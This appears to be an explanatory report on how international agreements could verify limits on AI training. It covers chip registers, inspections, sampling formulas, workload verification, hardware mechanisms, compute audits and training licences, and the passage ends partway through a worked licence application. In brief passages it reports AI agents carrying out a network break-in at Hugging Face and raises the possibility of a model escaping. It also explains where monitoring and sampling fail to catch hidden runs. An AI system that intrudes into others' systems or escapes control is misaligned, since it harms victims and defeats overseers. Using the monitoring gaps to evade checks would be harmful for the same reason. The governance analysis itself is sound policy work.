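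If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, as the draft assumes, the cluster limit would have to fall from sixteen chips to less than one within three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor single chips, and eventually ordinary computers. The draft therefore also bans research that makes AI training more efficient. This ban is much more intrusive than a limit on hardware and harder to verify, since a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on new methods unnoticed.

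### One site, from declaration to shutdown

Suppose a country that has joined the agreement has a site with 29,000 H100s, the number in the earlier example. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, the government must send a register of its chips to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. The register lists the chips' location, type, number, network connections and any serial numbers, and the government must update it at least every 90 days. The company keeps its building and chips, but owners of smaller collections might have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

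Inspectors then compare the register with sales and custody records, and count. They don't have to look at every chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI paper, propose checking a random sample. If the chips on the register are equally likely to be in the sample, then approximately:

chance of noticing a gap = 1 − (1 − share of chips checked)ᵐ, where *m* is the number of missing chips

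If 290 chips are missing, 1% of the total, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 17 are missing, just enough to form an illegal cluster elsewhere, the same sample has a 16% chance, and inspectors would have to check about 4,700 chips to reach 95%. Small thefts are therefore easy to miss, but 17 chips would take more than four years to complete a banned run at Meta's speed, compared with 100 days for 290.

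Inspectors would fit tamper-evident seals, point cameras at the racks and control what leaves the building, so that they don't have to start each count from scratch. The government would have to announce any transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working ones until the inspectorate certified that they had been destroyed. Otherwise an owner could falsely report a few hundred failures, which would be plausible at a site this large, and ship the chips elsewhere.

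A company planning a training run in the monitored range must hand over all its code and training data for supervised review, with an estimate of the FLOP it will use. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. During the run, the Coalition Technical Body can ask for saved versions of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. These powers are much greater than those of nuclear inspectors, who can report a problem but can't forbid a reactor to start.

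Monitoring at declared sites would be continuous. The draft also lets a country request a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site if it has credible information about a violation. The suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This makes it hard to remove servers, but staff inside could erase data in much less than 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

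The biggest weakness of challenge inspections is how the coalition authorises them. Each one needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The MIRI researchers expect both powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, which might well detect a violation but would not give anyone the right to enter the site.

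If inspectors can't establish that a site's chips are doing only permitted work, the owner or the national authorities must cut power to the chips, and the inspectors then verify that they stay off. This step therefore also depends on the host government's cooperation. An international body wouldn't need that cooperation if it could disable the chips remotely, but Scher and colleagues think a secure way to do this is probably two to five years of development away.

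### Counting plutonium and counting chips

Scher and Thiergart think governments may have to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites for decades and now covers more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Its work begins with bookkeeping. Each operator records the material that enters and leaves, and inspectors check the records by measuring what is there:

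material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because nobody can measure material in a chemical plant exactly. The IAEA therefore judges the size of a discrepancy against a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material to make one nuclear weapon. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 0.1% amounts to one significant quantity.

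The agency also sets a time within which inspectors should notice a diversion, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. The time is one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These times largely determine how often inspectors visit.

In some respects, chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. They are separate objects, so an honest count has no measurement error. Very few factories can make them, just as few plants can enrich uranium. But chips don't emit radiation, and Scher and Thiergart note that a lost or stolen chip is hard to find because it looks like any other computer hardware from a distance.

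A significant quantity of chips is also hard to define. At Meta's speed, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, which could be 290 chips for 100 days or 29,000 chips for one day. The New Carlisle site has the equivalent of about 740,000 H100s, enough in principle to do the same amount of calculation in under an hour. A monthly visit might catch somebody who had moved 290 chips to a secret site, but it would be useless against the misuse of a large declared site, which is a good reason for the draft to require continuous monitoring. The significant quantity of chips also shrinks as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics and changes far more slowly.

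The most important difference is that a careful count of a state's plutonium will show whether the state has diverted any, but counting a company's chips won't show whether it used them for a banned run. The company still has all of them afterwards, in the same racks with the seals intact. Counting can establish only that no chips have left for a secret site.

The nuclear record is mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA carries out most of its inspections, has 191 parties and has probably limited the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea left. A few such failures are tolerable if the aim is to limit the number of nuclear powers, but not if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, as MIRI believes.

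### What guards can't do

To tell a training run from a chatbot answering questions, an inspector needs evidence such as network measurements or a rerun of part of the work. The two look the same on camera and to a guard standing next to the rack.

Guards also can't stop an AI system from acting over a network. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, guards at the data centre would have noticed nothing, because the break-in happened over the network. A guard could cut the power once someone had raised the alarm, but this would stop the system only if it wasn't also running elsewhere. It would also shut down the work of every other customer sharing the hardware.

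Guards also cannot recover weights that somebody has already copied. Preventing theft is more promising, because frontier models are so large. IAPS points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, and that sending them out of a data centre unnoticed is difficult. Training methods are far easier to steal. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, some can leak in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. A rival that learned such a method would still need chips to use it, but perhaps far fewer than before.

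The MIRI researchers accept that their draft agreement cannot control open-weight models that are already public, so it limits only further training and does not try to stop people from running them. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these were already available to download. An unmonitored cluster of the permitted size, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to run Llama 3's largest model at 810 gigabytes. If such a model could already help someone cause extreme harm, the agreement would have come too late. The researchers acknowledge this when they argue for stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous system.

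### When a state refuses inspectors

If a state turns an inspector away, the inspector can only report it, and any response depends on what other countries are willing to do. The draft starts with incentives, by letting only members buy AI chips or the machines that make them. MIRI argues that not every country would have to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could restrain outsiders. This could work against most states, but probably not against China, which already makes some of its own AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers would catch up in about six months.

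If a state went ahead anyway, the draft prescribes sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, followed by "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

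Any member may decide that the evidence justifies an attack, and the Executive Council reviews the decision only afterwards. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. The draft also treats every unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3's training took, could therefore be grounds for bombing a data centre if milder measures had failed. This limit is a weak basis for starting a war, since its drafters call it a guess, though supporters can reply that a clear rule known in advance deters better than a vague one.

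States have used force against weapons programmes before. The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, which came to light in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that governments will sometimes risk attacking a country without nuclear weapons, but they are weak evidence of what the United States would do about a Chinese data centre, or China about an American one.

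#### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could restrain the great powers even without inspectors. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with espionage and covert hacking and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Expecting this should deter every state from trying. They think roughly this situation already exists, and want governments to make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on how sabotage would escalate and by building large data centres away from cities.

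Critics, including researchers at RAND and MIRI, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes threatening enough to sabotage, and a rival watching from outside might not see that point coming. Sabotage is also a much milder punishment than the destruction a country would face for starting a nuclear war. It might delay an AI project by a few months, and a government that expects to win permanent dominance may accept that risk.

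Better security could make this kind of deterrence more dangerous. A data centre at SL5 would keep out the spies and hackers that the early stages of sabotage rely on. Rival states would then know less about what was going on inside and have fewer options short of a missile strike. Most people who worry about stolen weights want that level of protection, with good reason, but it works against MAIM unless the state also lets inspectors in.

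#### The attacks of March 2026

Data centres have already come under military attack, though for other reasons. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* from RUSI, a British defence institute. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that drones or missiles struck all three, but Amazon's account agrees with RUSI's. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's cloud. It also reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

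The attack came during a war with the United States and Israel and was unrelated to enforcing a limit on AI. The strikes disabled two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirati region. They show that a state can disable large data centres with drones, and that company guards cannot protect against this. A training run might survive such an attack if its developer kept a saved copy of its progress elsewhere.

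Many of the people affected had no connection to the war. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* puts the number of disrupted Amazon services at about 60, and Kahn reports failures in banking and payments. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition could shut down an offending data centre without much collateral damage. That is plausible for a site that only trains AI models, and in their draft they do ask countries to keep AI chips apart from other computers. But they also allow the chips to stay in shared buildings where separation would be too inconvenient, and many AI chips share a building with other computers today.

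## How could an inspector check what the chips are computing?

Workload verification means checking what a set of chips has computed, ideally without exposing the operator's secrets. Counting the chips in a data centre doesn't show what they have computed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that even someone in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools.

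Many current proposals build on a scheme from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model). Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had arrived at those weights, and an inspector would later check the snapshots against these records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could train a model on chips outside the scheme.

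### From a declaration to a check

Take the site from the earlier examples, with 29,000 H100s. Over 100 days it has 69.6 million chip-hours to account for. The procedure would be roughly this:

1. The operator declares what it ran, giving the code, data, chips and hours for each job.
2. While the jobs run, the chips or the network equipment keep their own records. A record can be a hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The hash doesn't reveal the file, but the operator can't swap the file later, because a different file would give a different hash.
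3. The inspector picks some records at random, asks for the files behind them and repeats those pieces of the computation on trusted chips. The results should match the records.
4. The inspector adds up the hours. The declared work plus idle time has to equal the number of chips multiplied by the length of the period.

Repeating the work is practical because the inspector repeats only a small sample of it. If each record covers one hour of work by 100 chips, the site produces 696,000 records in the 100 days. Repeating the work in 300 of them takes 30,000 chip-hours, or 0.04% of the total, and a trusted cluster of 100 chips could do it in under two weeks.

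### How many records to check

If a share *f* of the records is false, and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

When 1% of the records are false, 300 samples give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of records that are false | 30 samples | 300 samples | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
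| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one record from a run that makes up a fraction *f* of a site's work, the inspector needs about 3 ÷ *f* samples, however many records there are. Larger sites require more samples because a run of a given size is a smaller share of their work. At the example site, 1% of the work over 100 days is 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold above which MIRI's draft agreement bans a run. At New Carlisle, which has the equivalent of about 740,000 H100s, 10²⁴ FLOP would be only 0.04% of the work over the same period, and the inspector would need about 7,700 samples.

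The formula holds only if the inspector draws each sample independently from the whole period. If all the false records come from one of the 100 days, an inspector who takes all 300 records from a single randomly chosen day has a 1% chance of picking that day, compared with the 95% chance of finding a false record that the formula gives. The records must also be complete, because nobody can sample work that left no record. The check must be reliable too. If repeating the work exposes a false record only half the time, the chance of finding one with 300 samples falls to 78%.

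Honest records can fail the check too. Chips of different types, or even the same chips on different days, may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so repeating a calculation can give a slightly different result. If one honest record in a thousand failed for this reason, an inspector who checked 300 would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, part of a working paper on verification, therefore proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch until they can attribute it to a fault or to cheating. It cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

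Sampling is also poor at finding rare events. Anthropic searched its own records in July 2026 and found six affected test runs among 141,006. A random sample of 300 would have had about a 1% chance of including any of them. The method is suited to catching somebody who spends a lot of compute on a forbidden project, but not an AI system that misbehaves for an hour.

### Making the hours add up

The last step deals with work that left no record. Scher and Thiergart call it compute accounting: the operator tries to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. The largest computation that could be hidden in the gap is:

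hidden FLOP = unexplained chip-hours × 3,600 × useful FLOP per second per chip

If 5% of the example site's hours are unexplained, that leaves 3.5 million chip-hours. This is enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed Meta got from its H100s, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ at the chip's theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The inspector can therefore rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but can rule out one of 10²⁵ only by assuming that nobody runs the chips much more efficiently than Meta did. Baker and colleagues list this among the open research problems, since inspectors need to know both how efficiently a cluster could run a given job and how much power it should draw while running it.

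Recognising training by its power use would be simpler than checking records. Scher and Thiergart think this is difficult when a state is trying to disguise its work, but more promising if inspectors have temporary access to the code and can learn the pattern of power use for each kind of job.

Even a perfect check can only show whether a developer followed the rules. As Baker and colleagues say, proving that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations doesn't prove that the limit was in the right place.

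### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible evidence into six layers. They drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and considered only computing work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Three layers rely on equipment, and the other three rely on people, such as the insiders and intelligence agencies discussed earlier.

| Layer | What it needs | How ready it is |
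|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Designs that all sides have vetted, chipmakers willing to adopt them, and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design | Some features are already common, but insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have vetted, small trusted clusters, and software that can confirm a cluster ran only the declared work | Some versions could go onto existing hardware; the strongest need redesigned parts near the chip |
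| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, trusted clusters, and tests for misleading code and data | Could go onto existing hardware, but has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Incentives and protection for staff who report violations | Could start soon; effect unclear |
| Staff interviews | Access to staff, and a way to notice lies or inconsistencies | Could start soon; effect unclear |
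| National intelligence | Informants, intercepts and hacking | Already exists; hard for others to check |

Using several layers helps because a violator would have to defeat all of them. If each of the three technical layers missed a violation 20% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But their failures would probably be related. Taps and sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyse or repeat the work, so a flaw in that cluster would weaken both.

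Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. But they expect violators could get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed next year would therefore have to rely mostly on people.

### What the chips could do themselves

#### Signed reports

A chip can contain a secret key and use it to sign a statement, for example about which software it has loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip and that nobody has altered the statement since.

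The most advanced form of this on the market is confidential computing, which NVIDIA's H100 and newer Blackwell chips offer. It shields a program and its data from the people who operate the machine. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains how a developer and an evaluator could use it to test a model. They agree on a program both can read, then the developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the questions. Both learn the result but nothing else about what the other supplied. The board adds that some states could probably break this secrecy.

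Confirming which program is running now is much easier than proving what a chip has done over the past 100 days. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even the H100 has no built-in sealed log, and anyone with full control of the host computer can reset or forge the chip's counters. Keeping the records in Shavit's scheme would therefore require new chips or an added device.

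Scher and Thiergart favour a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. In November 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A device that can block connections can also enforce rules, so it gives power to whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

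#### Limits on connections

Another way to prevent a large training run is to cut off the constant exchange of data it depends on. A chatbot, by contrast, sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside.

A limit of one megabyte a second on what each group of chips may send out would allow roughly 250,000 tokens of English text a second. But in ordinary training, the groups must exchange corrections to all the weights at every step. For a model the size of the largest Llama 3, those corrections come to about 810 gigabytes, which would take more than nine days to send once. Methods for training over long distances send far less data, so regulators would have to tighten the limit as those methods improve.

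At Meta's speed, a single group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only seven or eight months to reach 10²⁴. The idea therefore works much better for a rule aimed at frontier runs than for MIRI's draft. A group limited to answering questions might also be generating training data for a model elsewhere, which a speed limit would not reveal.

Scher and Thiergart think this method needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But they would need physical access to make sure nobody adds a cable.

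#### Location checks

A chip can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because a busy network also causes delays. Many owners would prefer this method to a visit from an inspector because it reveals only a chip's approximate location.

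Scher and Thiergart note that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so reliable location checks probably need better protection against tampering than current chips have. American lawmakers have proposed requiring location checks for exported chips.

### Checking how a company divides its compute

The schemes so far are designed to detect a forbidden training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a broader check on how much of a company's compute is used to make AI more capable. They published the plan in November through the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

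Each company would log every job with its chip-hours, chip type, time and user, along with details such as the model, code or data involved. It would convert all its chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and sort the jobs with a combination of AI and human judgement. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen give an example of what such a report might contain before and after a company slows its research:

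| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The proposal's main advantage over a FLOP limit is that it covers experiments as well as final training runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that if governments delay only the training runs, better algorithms will pile up. Companies could then make a sudden leap once they get permission to train, or someone could steal the algorithms.

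The hardest part is deciding what counts as capability research. Dean and Larsen include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, and admit that they have no precise definition. As one safeguard, each report would describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects not classed as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. By the sampling formula, if a tenth of the compute in this group were in the wrong category, a report would include at least one misplaced project 96% of the time. If only 1% were misplaced, it would include one 26% of the time. Both figures assume that a reader could spot the mistake from the company's own description.

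Dean and Larsen claim that auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They consider the basic procedure of logging, sorting and auditing too weak to verify a slowdown, so the 6% depends on additional measures. It also depends on two conditions that Lifland sets out: the company must use the compute that auditors can see in the way it claims, and it must not have other compute that they can't see. The figure is Dean and Larsen's estimate, not a trial result. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" and that they published quickly because they see the situation as urgent.

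If the figure means 6% of a company's total compute, an audit this accurate could confirm that a company had slowed down, but not that it had kept to a ban on large runs. Dean and Larsen want to cap capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. With a 6-point error, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, which would still be a large cut from 66%. But 6% of the compute OpenAI used in December 2025 is equivalent to about 104,000 H100s, which could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four weeks.

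### More assurance, fewer secrets

These checks also produce information that a rival would want. Daley argued in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy magazine, in August 2026 that each gain in assurance can expose something of strategic value. Measures to protect those secrets then make it harder to tell whether the other side is complying.

His main example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each inspection would have reassured the inspecting country and given it a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

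Daley says both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. A made-up case shows why a calculation would not have settled the matter. If there were 20 suspicious tremors a year and one of them was a test, three randomly chosen inspections would have a 15% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35% chance. Seven inspections would clearly be better, but still far from certain to find the test.

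Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare all training runs above a certain size. A single data centre might serve customers, a research laboratory and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking a run might need to know how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could use this information to work out how fast the country can mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks are. Even a series of plain totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. Domestic opponents of the agreement could point to any remaining doubt and demand more checks.

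His remedy, which he calls "filterability", is a system that separates the answer about compliance from everything else, so that the inspected country doesn't have to rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. The country should also be able to confirm what information has left the building. He considers it unproven that this would work against a determined state.

#### Methods that reveal less

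One design is described in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website. The inspector holds only signed hashes of the work. The operator opens a few randomly chosen underlying records inside a secure environment, which releases only the agreed answer. It is usually difficult to find chips that both sides trust for this. The online version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, avoids this problem by repeating the calculations on separate machines and comparing the results. Only simple analog parts, which both sides can inspect, have to be trustworthy.

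The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that rival states build and guard data centres together. It also suggests adding sealed meters to existing hardware to report energy use and traffic between chips. The meters can't reveal what a calculation contains, which protects secrets but also limits what an inspector can learn from them.

Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal the least, because they prove mathematically that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. A developer could prove that a training run used less than a certain amount of compute without showing anyone the code, data or weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that this can work at the scale of frontier models. The working paper on low-trust verification is more cautious and proposes switching to such proofs only if they become practical.

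These methods deal well with the fear of losing code or weights, but less well with Daley's point about patterns, because the timing and size of reports can be revealing even if the contents stay secret. Governments could ask for less, such as a yes or no every three months on whether any run had exceeded the limit. But a site like New Carlisle could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days, so the warning might come almost three months late. Every government would have to decide how much delay and doubt to accept, much as governments did in 1963.

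### What exists and what is still on paper

Nobody appears to have carried out the whole procedure, from declaration to final total, on a large cluster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that rules based on training compute still depend on developers reporting their own figures, because no technical method for verifying training exists.

Some of the parts already exist. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing usable today, on a limited scale, for work that isn't very sensitive. It expects data centres to need serious investment in security before they can use it for highly sensitive work. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, a 2024 paper, comes with public code that repeats a training run and deals with the small differences between chips. Its method needs much less time and storage than methods based on mathematical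 proof. But it was designed for customers who pay another company to train a model and want to check that it was trained properly. Those customers can see the model, so the method solves an easier problem than inspecting the data centre of a rival who wants to keep its model secret.

The rest is mostly still at the design stage. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or thoroughly tested, and Scher and Thiergart said in 2024 that the vast majority of their methods needed years of research. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether chip-based checks between states are feasible. Its most optimistic experts thought such checks would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic thought they were impossible. Even a finished design would take a few years to reach enough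 of the world's chips.

The field is small but growing. About 40 people attended an early workshop on verifying AI treaties, according to nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) in May, where topics included sensors, repeated computation and zero-knowledge proofs.

Until better tools are ready, governments could fill some of the gaps by letting inspectors into data centres. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with this access often don't need the more advanced technology. They can watch the chips directly instead of relying on a signed location report, and check the cables instead of trusting a device to limit the connections. This makes an early agreement more feasible, but it also brings the exposure that Daley warns about.

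## What would a licence to train a large model require?

A training licence is official permission that a developer must get before starting a training run. A government first has to decide which runs need a licence and what terms the licence sets. Inspectors and chip records can then show whether a developer kept to those terms.

### Licences and weaker controls

Under most AI rules, a developer may go ahead unless somebody stops it. Under a licence, it has to wait until somebody says yes.

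| Control | What the developer must do | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Give its name and basic facts about its models or hardware | Training goes ahead |
| Reporting | Publish or submit safety plans, test results and incidents | Training goes ahead |
| Testing before release | Let qualified testers examine the finished model | Training goes ahead, but release may have to wait |
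| Liability | Pay for harm it caused by carelessness | Training goes ahead, and victims can sue afterwards |
| Training licence | Show in advance that the run is safe enough | Training can't start |

California's law requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but no official has to approve the report.

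Liability gives developers a reason to be careful but doesn't specify which precautions to take. It works badly for extreme harm, because no company could compensate for the deaths of millions of people. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI needs both regulation and liability.

A power to halt a dangerous model differs from a licence in who has to prove their case. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill, which Anthropic has given to members of Congress, that contains such a power. To use it, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Under a licence, the burden of proof would fall on the developer. This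 matters a lot for AI because the evidence is often too thin for either side to prove its case.

### What a government could license

The earliest step a government could license is possessing many chips. MIRI's draft agreement comes close to this by allowing more than 16 H100s only at declared and monitored sites. Such a rule covers everyone who could do a large run, but also many people who never would. A licence to operate a data centre affects fewer people and suits rules on guards, locks and record-keeping. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the licence holder would often not be the company that decides what to train.

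A government could also license the developer, much as it licenses banks. The regulator would review the company's staff, security and past conduct, perhaps once a year, and the company could then train models without asking each time. This is the least disruptive option for a company that does thousands of experiments, but the regulator would learn little about an unusually risky run. It would learn more by licensing each run, but someone would have to define where a run begins and ends. This is difficult because developers often train a model in several stages and sometimes start from an older one.

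Licensing a model's release lets testers examine the finished model, but by then thieves may have taken the weights or the model may have escaped. An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so a release licence would not have covered it. A regulator could also combine the options by licensing developers every year and requiring separate permission only for their largest runs.

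### The proposals since 2023

In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could withdraw licences from developers that broke safety standards. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest to apply, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as help to create a new biological agent.

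Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made a fuller case two months later in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models spread quickly. They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards. One possible form of enforcement was licensing, which they suggested for the wide deployment of frontier models and, more tentatively, for their development.

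That September, the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law under which developers of advanced general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent oversight body. To keep it, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, look after their data and report incidents. They would not need separate permission for each training run. Congress never enacted the framework.

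The idea of approval before training came back in 2026, this time inside the companies. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, a structured argument about risk backed by evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover deployment. OpenAI's own executives approve the documents, so the guidelines don't create a licence.

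Amodei's proposals have moved in the same direction. In June 2026 he wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, much as aircraft undergo technical inspection, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he was proposing five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says they would require a risk assessment when a developer starts to train a new frontier model, and another when the developer's staff start to use it. Authorities could stop both training and release if a model didn't meet the safety and security standards for its level of capability. This power is stronger than the one in Anthropic's draft bill, though developers would apparently not need permission to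 start training.

Some politicians want to ban such projects instead of having a regulator approve them. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### One developer applies

Suppose a developer wants to do a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the amount xAI used for Grok 4. No American agency issues licences for such runs, so the likely steps have to be inferred from the proposals and from the rules OpenAI now sets for its own staff.

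#### The application

The developer plans a model with 2 trillion active parameters and 42 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule, that takes:

6 × 2 trillion × 42 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

It has reserved 145,000 H100s for 100 days. They would do the same amount of calculation if they ran at the speed Meta got from its chips. They would draw about 200 megawatts and cost about $700 million at $2 an hour per chip.

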